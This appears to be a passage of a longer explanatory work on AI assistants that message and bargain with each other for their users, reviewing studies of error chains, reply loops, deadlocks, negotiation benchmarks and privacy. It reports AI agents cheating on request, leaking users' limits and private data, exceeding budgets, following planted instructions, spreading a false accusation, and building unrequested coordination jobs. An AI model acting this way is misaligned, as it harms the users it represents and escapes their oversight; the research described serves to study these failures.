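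A capable assistant could in principle make up for this by refusing to lie. In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model such as GPT-4o. When told to cheat as much as possible, most people refused, even though refusing cost them money, but the models usually complied. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

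Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. General reminders to behave ethically reduced cheating less than a specific ban on misreporting the die rolls. The ban worked best when it was part of the user's own request, but it still didn't stop every model from cheating. A seller who wants honest replies would therefore do better to write "never say that I'm at home unless I've told you so" than "be honest with buyers", though he would have to think of that rule before the first buyer arrived.

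## How errors grow when two assistants answer each other

Usman learned that something was wrong with the keyboard sale when he was standing outside Matt Robb's building and Robb didn't come down. If Usman had also had an assistant writing for him, the two assistants could have set a price, place and time without either man reading the messages. Each assistant would have relied on what the other sent, including any mistakes.

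### Six messages and two filters

Suppose the user's assistant and a plumber's assistant need six messages to arrange a visit: a request, an offer, a question about the price, an answer, an acceptance and a confirmation. Each message has to pass the receiving assistant's filter, which lets through 98% of the messages that matter, as in the inbox example. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six get through is

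0.98⁶ ≈ 0.886, or about 89%.

About 11% of such exchanges would therefore lose at least one message. If the plumber read his own mail and never overlooked anything, only the three messages to the user could be lost, and the figure would be about 6%.

An assistant that gets no answer can send its message again. If the second attempt also has an independent 98% chance, each message gets through 99.96% of the time, and all six get through in 99.8% of exchanges. Resending corrects random errors much better than systematic ones. If the filter archived the plumber's offer because it didn't recognise his address, it will probably archive the second copy for the same reason.

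Errors in the same exchange may also be related. In the extreme case, both assistants run the same model and it treats every message in the thread alike, so either all six messages get through or none do, and 98% of exchanges succeed. The true success rate must lie between 88%, if no two errors fall in the same exchange, and 98%. Sharing a model can therefore reduce the number of failed exchanges, but the failures may affect the same people every time.

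### Shared models and shared mistakes

Suppose the plumber writes to ten customers, and each customer's assistant has a 30% chance of mistaking him for a salesman and archiving his message. If the assistants err independently, the chance that all ten archive it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If they all run the same model with the same instructions, that chance could be as high as 30%. On average seven customers see his message in either case, but with a shared model he may lose all his customers at once without knowing why.

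Hiring offers some evidence of this, because many employers screen applicants with software from the same few companies. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4 million applications that one company's algorithms had screened. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would predict. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to all ten jobs, so the figure doesn't show how many the software misjudged.

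A shared model also weakens the second assistant as a check on the first. Suppose each assistant overlooks a fraction p of fraudulent messages, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The chance that both overlook the same fraud is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each assistant misses 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss the same error 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.78, this rises to 8%, so the second assistant catches only about a fifth of what the first one missed.

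A correlation that high is plausible. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, even though the models came from three different companies. However, this measure exaggerates how alike the models are, because it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

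*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by looking only at questions that two models both got wrong and counting how often they gave the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher when the models had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size, and when both were more accurate. Using an assistant from a different company should therefore help, but perhaps less as the models improve.

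Using different models may not always be better than sharing one. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that a single shared algorithm makes it more likely that some people are shut out everywhere. It finds that varied algorithms provide better information if the shared one is no better than each of the alternatives. But if one model is much better at recognising fraud, two assistants that both use it may still catch more than two that use different, weaker models. However, *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of simulated freight markets, cites an earlier result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that when many firms adopt the same algorithm, everyone can end up worse off, even if it is better than anything each firm had before.

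### The $23 million book about flies

Two programs can also produce an error that neither would make alone. In spring 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies starting at $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

Eisen watched the prices and worked out what was happening, as he explains in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If P is bordeebook's price, the next day's price was

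0.9983 × 1.270589 × P ≈ 1.2684P.

The price therefore rose by about 27% a day and doubled roughly every three days. For any two such rules with multipliers a and b, the price after n rounds is the starting price times (ab)ⁿ. The price grows without limit if ab is greater than 1, stays the same if ab is 1, and falls towards zero if ab is less than 1.

| The two rules | Product | What happens to the price |
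|---|---|---|
| One seller charges 0.17% less, the other 27% more | 1.268 | Doubles about every three rounds |
| One charges 10% less, the other 10% more | 0.99 | Halves about every 69 rounds |
| Both charge 0.17% less | 0.997 | Halves about every 204 rounds |

Each rule made sense by itself. The first seller wanted to undercut its rival slightly. Eisen guesses that the second didn't own a copy and planned to buy its rival's if anyone ordered one, so its price had to cover that purchase. Either seller could have tested its rule against a fixed price and found nothing wrong.

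Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. From there, under the same two rules, bordeebook's price would have reached $23 million again in 51 days. Neither program checked its price against those of the used copies on the same page.

Nobody seems to have lost money on the $23 million textbook, and a current language model would probably question that price. It might not question a series of small, reasonable changes. Suppose two assistants are arranging a one-hour meeting, and each adds 10% to the other's suggested length in case the meeting overruns. After eight messages, the meeting is 129 minutes long. Multipliers whose product is below 1 can also cause trouble. If each assistant asks for an answer in half the time the other allowed, a 24-hour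 deadline shrinks to about 22 minutes after six messages, and by then both may be interrupting their users.

### Reply loops

A *reply loop* occurs when two automatic responders keep answering each other. The classic case is two people on holiday who have both set up automatic notices. Each notice triggers the other until one of the two people returns. A worse version, which programmers call "sorcerer's apprentice mode", occurs when each message triggers several more. If every message triggers two, the tenth round alone has 1,024 messages.

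Email engineers found ways to prevent this long before language models. Moore (2004) set out an internet standard, RFC 3834, in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*.

| What the standard recommends | How it stops a loop | Why it may not work for an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mark automatic replies in the message's hidden header | The other program can recognise them | An assistant using its user's account may not add the mark |
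| Don't answer marked messages | The second program stays silent | Two assistants that obeyed could never arrange anything |
| Don't send the same person the same notice again for several days, by default seven | The program sends one notice and stops | An assistant writes a different reply each time |
| Leave the return address for automatic mail empty | The other program has nowhere to send a reply | An assistant usually wants an answer |

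The limit on repeats works even when the other program follows no rules, because a loop needs both sides to keep sending. One holiday notice with this limit is therefore enough to end a loop.

Moore's standard describes a "personal responder" as a program that answers for one person, including one that classifies a message and chooses a suitable reply. This description fits today's assistants well. But the standard's limit on repeat replies was meant for holiday notices, which an assistant's replies rarely resemble. The standard also covers only email, so it doesn't address loops on WhatsApp or Facebook Marketplace.

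An assistant can start repeating itself even without another program. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe six assistants they ran in early 2026 using OpenClaw, the program that deleted Summer Yue's mail. They told one to check its email and "respond when appropriate", but nobody told it when to stop, so it kept replying to messages it had already answered. The team needed several days to fix the instruction, and finally allowed it to answer only unread mail. OpenClaw wakes an assistant every 30 minutes by default, so one that answered the same message at every check would send 48 replies a day. If another assistant answered each of those, both inboxes would fill quickly.

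The team also tried to cause a loop on purpose. One of the twenty researchers testing the assistants told two of them, Ash and Flux, to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The original version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reported that the conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The team later proofread the paper against its records, as Agents of Chaos' *Suggestions* explains. The revised version reports that the exchange lasted about one hour, until both assistants cancelled the scheduled jobs that kept it going, and gives no token count.

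Even 60,000 tokens is only about 45,000 words, so the cost was probably small. The experiment is weak evidence that ordinary assistants will loop for long, because the instruction to end every message with a question made a loop very likely, and the assistants eventually stopped without help. It is more worrying that during that hour they designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, which nobody had requested, and Flux set up another job to check for messages from Ash indefinitely.

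In another test, Flux mistook its own messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy's. Ash correctly described what was going wrong but didn't intervene, and Flux took about six minutes to sort out the confusion.

In *What 1.191B Tokens Taught Us About Agent Supervision*, Mumega, a small developer, describes a much larger loop that it caused by mistake in May 2026. One AI agent had a rule to acknowledge every progress report from another and immediately assign the next step. The rule had no stopping condition, and the two agents ran for six hours and used about 1.19 billion tokens. Nobody else has confirmed these figures, but a sensible manager might write the same rule.

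Even capable models do not always notice that they are repeating themselves. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a set of office tasks for AI agents, both weak and strong models got stuck in loops. One model made the same failing request 137 times in a row before it wrote down what it was trying to do, and Claude Opus 4.6 ended its longest run with 27 empty commands. An assistant may also be unable to stop after deciding to. One assistant, Ash, announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it had no way to mute incoming messages and answered whenever somebody new wrote to it.

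### When both assistants wait

A loop produces a pile of messages that somebody may notice, but in a *deadlock*, each assistant waits for the other and neither sends anything.

Suppose the user has told her assistant not to accept an appointment until the plumber confirms it, and the plumber has told his assistant not to reserve a slot until the customer confirms. Her assistant writes that Thursday is fine once he confirms, and his assistant replies that she can have Thursday once she confirms. Both assistants then wait for confirmation. Each has followed its instructions and can truthfully report that it is waiting, but the plumber goes to another customer on Thursday.

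*DPBench* (2026) tests language models on a famous version of this problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, they are deadlocked and nobody can eat. When five copies of the same model acted at the same moment without talking, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. When the copies acted one at a time, four of the six models tested had no deadlocks.

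Two old remedies from computer science eliminated the deadlocks even for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt either told all the philosophers to pick up the forks in a fixed order, or told one of them to start from the opposite side. The equivalent for appointments would be a rule that whoever offers the slot confirms first. Both assistants have to follow the same rule, which is difficult if they come from different companies.

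A time limit would also help. For example, an assistant that had waited two hours for a confirmation could ask its user what to do. But if both assistants withdrew their offers after two hours and proposed new times, their messages could cross and the problem would start again. Two copies of the same model may be especially prone to this. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites experiments in which language models kept making similar choices even when the game rewarded them for differing, whereas people learned to differ.

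### How a guess becomes a fact

When two assistants keep talking, they may develop *false common ground*, a belief that neither knows to be true but both treat as settled because each has heard it from the other. Suppose a user's assistant tells a plumber's assistant that the user will probably be home by four, a guess based on her calendar. The plumber's assistant replies, "Confirmed, customer home from four." The user's assistant reads this as confirmation and adds the visit to her calendar. If she checks the thread, she will find two messages that agree, though both rest on the same guess.

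The mistake also makes an assistant too confident. If the original guess had a 70% chance of being right, the odds were 7 to 3. An assistant that counts the reply as a second, equally reliable source will multiply the odds to 49 to 9, or 84%. If it counts another restatement the same way, it will reach 93%. The probability is still 70%, because neither assistant has learned anything new about when she will be home.

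*Agents of Chaos* describes two assistants, Doug and Mira, that reinforced each other's faulty reasoning. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts, including the one on the chat service Discord. Both assistants correctly rejected the email. But they checked the story by asking the Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story were true, and then treated each other's agreement as further proof. One described the other's matching conclusion as "good redundancy".

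*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) measured how well pairs of models build and keep a shared plan. Two agents drew on one pool of resources, and each had private projects that turned particular amounts of them into points, for example three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. The agents could send up to five messages each before deciding simultaneously what to buy. If together they asked for more of any resource than the pool held, neither got any points. Each game had four rounds, and the researchers ran 720 games with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

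Yao and colleagues used only problems that each model could solve alone when given all the information. The pairs still asked for too much in 15.7% of rounds. The rate was 6.9% when their goals were fully compatible and 24.7% when those goals conflicted most. The table shows the results for the games with the most conflict.

| Pair | Rounds in which both got nothing | Share of the best possible joint score |
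|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 23% | 68% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 30% | 64% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 39% | 57% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 mini | 11% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini with Qwen 3.5 Flash | 17% | 74% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 64% |

Many failures followed an apparent agreement. A language model labelled the transcripts and found a broken agreement in 42% of the rounds in which the pair asked for too much. Its labels agreed only moderately with human judgements, so this figure is approximate. Sometimes one agent proposed a split, the other accepted, and the first then made a new plan without referring to its proposal. Agents also accepted proposals too early. They usually made their first proposal in the opening message, before either side had explained what it needed, and Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of such proposals.

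Talking still helped far more than it hurt. In the games with the most conflict, pairs that couldn't exchange messages asked for too much in 78% of rounds and got only 18% of the best joint score, while pairs that could got 63%. After a round in which they earned nothing, pairs almost never repeated the same purchases, and they earned points in 83% of the following rounds. They often kept mediocre plans, however, because they had no such clear sign that those plans needed changing.

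In tests with GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, the researchers then showed both agents the full details of each other's projects before they talked.

| | Private projects | Projects visible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which both got nothing | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Rounds with mistaken beliefs about each other's plans | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with a broken agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Rounds with the best possible result | 52.9% | 50.0% |

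Sharing the facts almost eliminated the misunderstandings but did little to reduce broken agreements. It also made the agents less likely to revise a poor plan: they repeated 47% of such plans unchanged, up from 23%. For two assistants arranging a visit, a shared record of the facts would help reduce false common ground, especially if it distinguished what the user had said from what her assistant had inferred. The assistants would also need to check the record before acting, or one could still book something other than what it had agreed to.

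Yao and colleagues tested small and mid-range models in an artificial game, but not the leading models or pairs of people. Stronger models may keep their agreements more reliably. Real assistants may also get less feedback than the agents in the game, which were told the result after every round. For example, if two assistants agree on the wrong day for a plumber's visit, the mistake may go unnoticed until the plumber arrives.

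### When a second assistant helps

The mixed pairs in the first table suggest that a second assistant can be useful if it behaves differently from the first. In the games with the most conflict, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini did better together than either did with a copy of itself. The advantage shrank when the assistants' goals were compatible, and a weak partner could then make the result worse.

A second assistant reduces errors only if it catches more mistakes than it adds. Suppose 10% of the first assistant's messages contain a mistake. The second catches 60% of these by questioning or rejecting the message, but introduces mistakes into another 2% of messages when it restates them. The error rate falls from 10% to 6%. If the second assistant tends to overlook the same things as the first and catches only 10% of the mistakes, the rate rises to 11%. It must also be selective, because questioning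 every message would catch every mistake but prevent the assistants from arranging anything.

*Agents of Chaos* describes both outcomes. When a researcher tried to get Ash to broadcast a message with hidden instructions for other assistants, Ash decoded the instructions and refused to send the message, which stopped the attack. In a later test, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and reported an invented emergency involving a named person. Ash emailed the false accusation to all its contacts, and worried recipients soon asked about it.

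In the most encouraging case, a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. When the two later read each other's summaries in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the requests followed a pattern typical of manipulation. Mira agreed and said it would stop complying. Nobody had told them to discuss the requests, and Doug's objection was useful because Doug had judged the same request differently. However, Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira may have complied again the next time someone asked.

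A question also has to reach somebody who knows the answer. If the plumber's assistant asks whether the user will really be home at four, her assistant could check with her or look at the calendar again. If it looks only at the thread, it will find its own earlier guess and the confirmation from the plumber's assistant.

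## What happens when assistants bargain for their users

Once the plumber's assistant knows when the user will be home, it may ask what she is willing to pay. Suppose she has told her own assistant to get the leak fixed for under $300, but not whether she would be content to pay $290, whether she would rather wait a week than pay more than $200, or whether it may tell the plumber that water is coming through her ceiling. Where her instructions don't cover something, her assistant follows its model's habits. Some models close a deal whenever they can, some concede when the other side pushes, and some treat a budget as the price to aim for. She might pay $295 for the repair and never learn that the plumber would have accepted $220.

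### Five budgets for one phone

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested how nine language models bargained when the buyer had a budget. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over 50 products with real retail prices, which included electronics, vehicles and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The researchers told the buyer to get the lowest price it could, reject anything over budget, and not reveal the budget unless necessary.

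The table applies their five budgets to an invented phone that retails for $1,000 and cost the shop $700.

| Budget | Amount | Prices within both sides' limits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% above retail | $1,200 | $700 to $1,200 |
| Retail price | $1,000 | $700 to $1,000 |
| Halfway between retail and wholesale | $850 | $700 to $850 |
| Wholesale cost | $700 | $700 only |
| 20% below wholesale | $560 | None |

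A buyer with $560 should leave without the phone, but some models repeatedly bought it anyway. Across all five budgets, Qwen2.5-7B overspent 11.8% of the time and GPT-3.5 6.3%, compared with 2–3% for GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. No model overspent when the budget was at or above the retail price, so only buyers with less than that were at risk.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives an example in which a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs $1,000. The agent bought it for $900, which was $400 more than its user had allowed, apparently because it counted an expensive phone as a better result than no phone. Judged by the discount, the agent still did fairly well, since it got 10% off.

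Generous budgets led some buyers to overpay. Some sellers asked early on how much the buyer had to spend, and many buyers told them. The seller then set its price close to that figure, even if it was above the retail price, and the buyer accepted. In the invented example, a buyer that says it has $1,200 might pay $1,150 for a $1,000 phone. DeepSeek's two models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never overpaid in this way, but the other four models sometimes did.

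Buyers with more money also bargained less. The average discount shrank as the budget grew, and it varied by almost nine percentage points between budgets, or about $90 on the phone. Part of this gap may be unavoidable, because someone with $700 can buy the phone only at a large discount. But Zhu and colleagues noticed that buyers with ample budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget. The assistant seems to treat the budget as what the phone is worth to the user, but a user who types "up to $1,200" may mean that her card will be declined above that figure.

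The researchers then compared strong and weak models on 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. The next table applies the average discounts to the same phone.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Price paid | Shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | $939 | $239 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | $970 | $270 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | $827 | $127 |

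A buyer with a weaker model loses much less than a seller with one. Across the actual products, these buyers paid 1–2% more, while these sellers took in 7–14% less. The 14% is the fall in the price paid, although Stanford HAI describes it as lost profit. The shop's costs stay the same, so its profit falls by a larger percentage. In the example, a 12% lower price cuts the shop's profit by 47%.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and one of them, GPT-3.5, is no longer a realistic choice for negotiating a sale. The rates of overspending are therefore out of date, but a gap between better and worse models could persist as both improve. Anthropic found such a gap between two models it released within weeks of each other.

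### The folding bike

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market that the company ran among its staff in San Francisco in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

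Anthropic ran three more copies of the market in which nothing was actually exchanged. In two of the four markets, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

A participant named Rowan asked for an agent that talked like a down-on-his-luck cowboy. The agent advertised for a bike and said it had up to $100 to spend. Celine's agent offered a folding bike that needed repairs, asking around $75. Rowan's agent suggested $55, Celine's suggested splitting the difference, and they settled on $65. When Haiku was the model selling for Celine, the same buyer got the same bike for $38.

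When two agents split the difference, the one with the more extreme opening offer has an advantage. If Celine's agent had asked for $95 and Rowan's had still answered with $55, the midpoint would have been $75. Opus tended to start higher. It asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several agents bid, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and got $35.

On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the mean price, which was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

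### Who noticed

The people with Haiku don't seem to have noticed. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. These averages don't show that individual deals were fair, because a market in which half the deals cheated the buyer and half cheated the seller could also average 4. Satisfaction is a better measure, and Opus users were only slightly more satisfied, a difference that could be due to chance.

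Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one. With so few people, the true share preferring Opus could be from about 41% to 78%, so the survey can't rule out that many people would notice the difference. A loss of $2.45 on a second-hand book may also be too small for people to care about.

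But the participants could see all four results when they answered, while an ordinary user sees only one price. If her assistant pays $970 for a phone that a better assistant would have bought for $939, she sees a $30 saving and is probably pleased. As with the messages her assistant archives, she gets no feedback on the outcome she missed.

### Who wrote the instructions

Some participants in Project Deal told Claude to negotiate hard, and others wanted it to be nice to their colleagues. The tough instructions made no significant difference to whether an item sold or to what buyers paid. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews.

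*Agentic Interactions* (2026) suggests the opposite. In this study, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over the $4,000 difference. Participants wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a larger bonus the more of the $4,000 their agents won.

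Although everyone had the same goal, results depended heavily on who had written the instructions, and they varied at least as much as when people haggled over the car themselves. Personal characteristics such as gender and personality explained about 17% of the variation, though the agents had no access to them. The text of the instructions, converted into numbers that represent its meaning, explained 63%. Using a better model made little difference.

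Imas and colleagues use *machine fluency* to mean the ability to write instructions that get an agent to do what one wants. A confident haggler may lack it if he bargains by instinct and would never think to write down what he does. They also warn of *specification hazard*, which arises because nobody can write instructions for every situation, and users can't inspect the aims a model pursues in situations the instructions don't cover.

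The two studies differ partly because their agents got instructions in different ways. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed people and their answers went into a prompt for each agent, which probably reduced the effect of differences in how well people write prompts. Participants in the Camry study wrote the whole strategy themselves. An assistant that interviews its user before bargaining could therefore narrow the gap between fluent and clumsy writers, though the gap between models would remain.

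A short interview also leaves things out. When one of Anthropic's employees collected the snowboard Claude had bought for him, he found it was the same model as the one he already owned. Claude had judged his taste correctly, but the employee hadn't thought to mention that he didn't need a second snowboard.

### Five duties and a broadband bill

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, sets out the duties a human negotiator owes a client. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) turned five of these duties into automatic checks for a benchmark called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. It runs each of 252 situations, such as disputing a hospital bill or selling a bicycle, with seven different tactics by the other party. Liu tested 17 models whose weights anyone can download.

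| Duty | What the benchmark looks for | How often it happened, from best model to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Agreeing to terms worse than the user's limit | 1–26% of negotiations |
| Authority | Accepting an offer, or sharing a protected document, without the approval the user required | 2–23% |
| Confidentiality | Telling the other party the user's limit | 2–80% |
| Candour | Asking the user to approve an amount nobody has offered | 0–27% |
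| Diligence | Failing to appeal to someone senior when a company stonewalls | 25–93% of such cases |

The confidentiality check also covers private facts, such as a diagnosis, and weaknesses, such as a deadline. Liu counts a negotiation as a success only if it ends correctly without a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The best model, Gemma 4 26B, succeeded 75% of the time, and the worst two succeeded 6% of the time. A simple program that Liu wrote for comparison succeeded 92% of the time, though it had built-in information about how the scenarios label sensitive documents.

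Researchers have often judged negotiating agents by how many agreements they reach, which doesn't measure any of these duties. Liu shows this with a program that accepts the first offer it gets. The program reached an agreement in every scenario but never succeeded, and 99% of its agreements had terms worse than the user's limit. The language models did better, but 48% of their 13,755 agreements involved at least one breach. In a tenth of the scenarios no acceptable agreement existed, so a model that made any deal in them failed.

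The models that reached more agreements also tended to be more faithful, so agreement rates can help a developer choose between models. But a user can't judge from these rates whether her own deal was good.

In one scenario, a user wanted credit from her broadband company and would accept no less than $145. When the company offered $140, her agent, the otherwise careful Gemma 4 26B, asked for $165. But it also revealed her minimum by saying she would file a complaint if they couldn't agree on "at or above $145", and the company paid exactly $145.

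To score such results, Liu uses the formula

(v − r) / (v* − r),

where v is the amount agreed, r is the user's limit and v* is the most a faithful agent could have got. Here v and r are both $145, so the score is zero whatever v* was. If the company would have gone up to $185, keeping quiet and settling at $165 would have scored (165 − 145) / (185 − 145), or 0.5. The agent kept to the user's limit but not her secret, and 16 of the 17 models gave limits away more often than they broke them.

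When Liu added one sentence to the reference program's messages to reveal the limit, the program's average score fell from 0.70 to zero. This is the worst case, because the other party in the benchmark is a program that always exploits any limit revealed to it, which real assistants often fail to do. Liu also turned the models' reasoning off or down and tested none of the leading commercial models, which may reveal less.

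In 30% of situations, the simulated user tightened the limit partway through. Of the agreements reached after that, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. The later instruction did not reliably replace the earlier one, as also happened when Robb tried to stop Muse from sharing his address.

### The agent that gives way

In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) measured how much a negotiation's result depends on the agent that asks and how much on the agent that can refuse. One agent had $100 and instructions to keep as much as possible, but could give some away if it thought that reasonable. The other tried to raise money for a person or group in need. Fifteen agents played both roles against each other in 1,049 games.

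Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in the amount transferred, and which agent asked for it explained 2%. Much of this gap came from three agents that gave away almost nothing and two that the researchers had trained to persuade people. Without those five, the figures were 22% and 4%.

All the agents had the same instructions, but wording like "if you think it reasonable" was open to interpretation, and each model interpreted it differently. Some refused the opening request in 27% of games and others in every game. Those that refused more often generally lost less. When an agent's first gift was $5 or less, it eventually gave everything away in 4% of games, compared with 95% when the first gift was over $50.

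Training could create or remove the habit of giving in. Sadab and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 persuasive conversations that contained almost no refusals. When it held the money, it then gave away 84% instead of 12%. They trained another small model on the behaviour of two agents that never lost, and its losses fell from 95% to 1%. A company that trains an assistant to sell persuasively might therefore also make it too willing to grant refunds. A test for harmful requests wouldn't reveal this, because asking for a refund is legitimate.

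*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which people designed negotiating agents. Across more than 180,000 negotiations between these agents, warm ones consistently did better. MIT Sloan (2026) describes warmth here as being friendly, empathic and sociable, and an agent can be all of these while refusing to lower its price. But a user who tells her assistant to "be nice about it" can't be sure it will be friendly without also giving way on price.

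### A sister's Netflix code

Assistants also ask each other for things other than money. In September 2026, Aaron Via posted on X that he had asked his assistant, Instinct, made by a start-up of the same name, to get his sister's Netflix code from her Instinct. Hylak (2026) used the post, which had over a million views by then, to argue in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* that privacy between assistants is already not working.

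Via doesn't say in his post whether his sister minded, or whether her assistant asked her. Many people would give a brother the code. But a thief who had taken over Via's account could have sent the same request, and an assistant that doesn't check with her would answer the thief the same way it answers Via.

Instinct needs wide access to be useful. *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (Bhatia, 2026) describes using it for email, flights and daily tasks, and finds it both extremely good and worrying for privacy.

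Software can stop one person's assistant from opening another person's mailbox, but Hylak objects that it can't easily control what an assistant tells another about data it already has. He would be happy for his roommate's assistant to ask his own whether he had recently bought dish soap, but not to ask for the most embarrassing thing he has ever bought. His assistant would have to read the same list of orders to answer either question, so a permission to read the list can't allow one question and block the other.

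Hylak expects models will have to learn social rules, such as keeping a surprise party secret. In another post he reproduces, a woman had her Instinct contact her boyfriend's to plan a surprise, and his Instinct then sent him a text. If it told him about the plan, it was arguably being loyal, since it works for him, but a friend would have known to keep quiet.

### What two assistants need to know

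To arrange a visit, the plumber's assistant needs the user's address, a description of the leak and a time when somebody will be home. If it proposes three o'clock, the user's assistant only needs to reply, "No, but four is fine." An assistant trying to be helpful might write, "She's at the hospital for a scan until three, so four would be better." The extra detail explains the refusal and sounds considerate, but the plumber didn't need it, and the user may not have told even her family about the scan.

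A reply about whether one hour is free reveals very little, but an assistant with no limit on its questions can reconstruct the other user's 40-hour working week in 40 questions. The replying assistant reveals less if it offers two or three possible times instead of answering every question.

Prices work differently because the two sides want opposite things. If the user would pay up to $300 and the plumber would accept as little as $200, any price in between suits both. If her assistant reveals the $300, the plumber's assistant can ask for the full amount. But if her assistant hides both her limit and the fact that she could wait until Tuesday, when the plumber will be next door anyway, they may both miss a cheaper visit.

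Liu's benchmark partly tests how assistants handle such questions. In one tactic, the other party asks for a private fact it doesn't need or tries to find out the user's limit. Depending on the model, agents complied in 2–56% of these negotiations. When a company's agent asked for the last four digits of a customer's Social Security number "for security", Gemma 4 31B supplied them. In another tactic, the message contains a planted instruction to hand over identity details or accept an offer, and agents followed it in 5–57% of cases. Liu also lists ConVerse, MAGPIE and POLAR-Bench, which test what agents disclose without putting a price on the harm. The other parties in Liu's scenarios include roommates and subletters but no relatives, so the results don't show how often an assistant would give a code to a brother's assistant.

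Making an assistant secretive can make it less successful in negotiations. Liu tried three remedies on Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of duties made no significant difference to its success. A stricter set of instructions from another benchmark reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations ending in agreement fell from 59% to 26%, and overall success got worse. A software guard stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but didn't affect what the model disclosed, because it didn't check the messages.

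### A go-between after the deal

Human bargainers face the same dilemma. Yang and Nyarko (2026) explain in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* that when someone reveals private information, both sides share the gains, but only the person who reveals it risks exploitation. Each side therefore holds back, though both would prefer the deal they could reach by being open.

One remedy is for a go-between to ask for private information only after the two sides have a deal. In one experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over a fictional web domain. After some of the pairs had agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person in confidence and drafted a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both accepted it. A buyer who urgently needs the domain has good reason to hide her deadline while the price is still being negotiated. Once the price is agreed, she can safely reveal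 the deadline, and the go-between may discover that the seller wants a quick sale too.

Both people accepted the new agreement in 87% of cases. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms, which the pairs had almost never thought of on their own. These participants rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than pairs who had no go-between. Some of that difference might come from having a patient listener, because nobody interviewed the other pairs about their interests.

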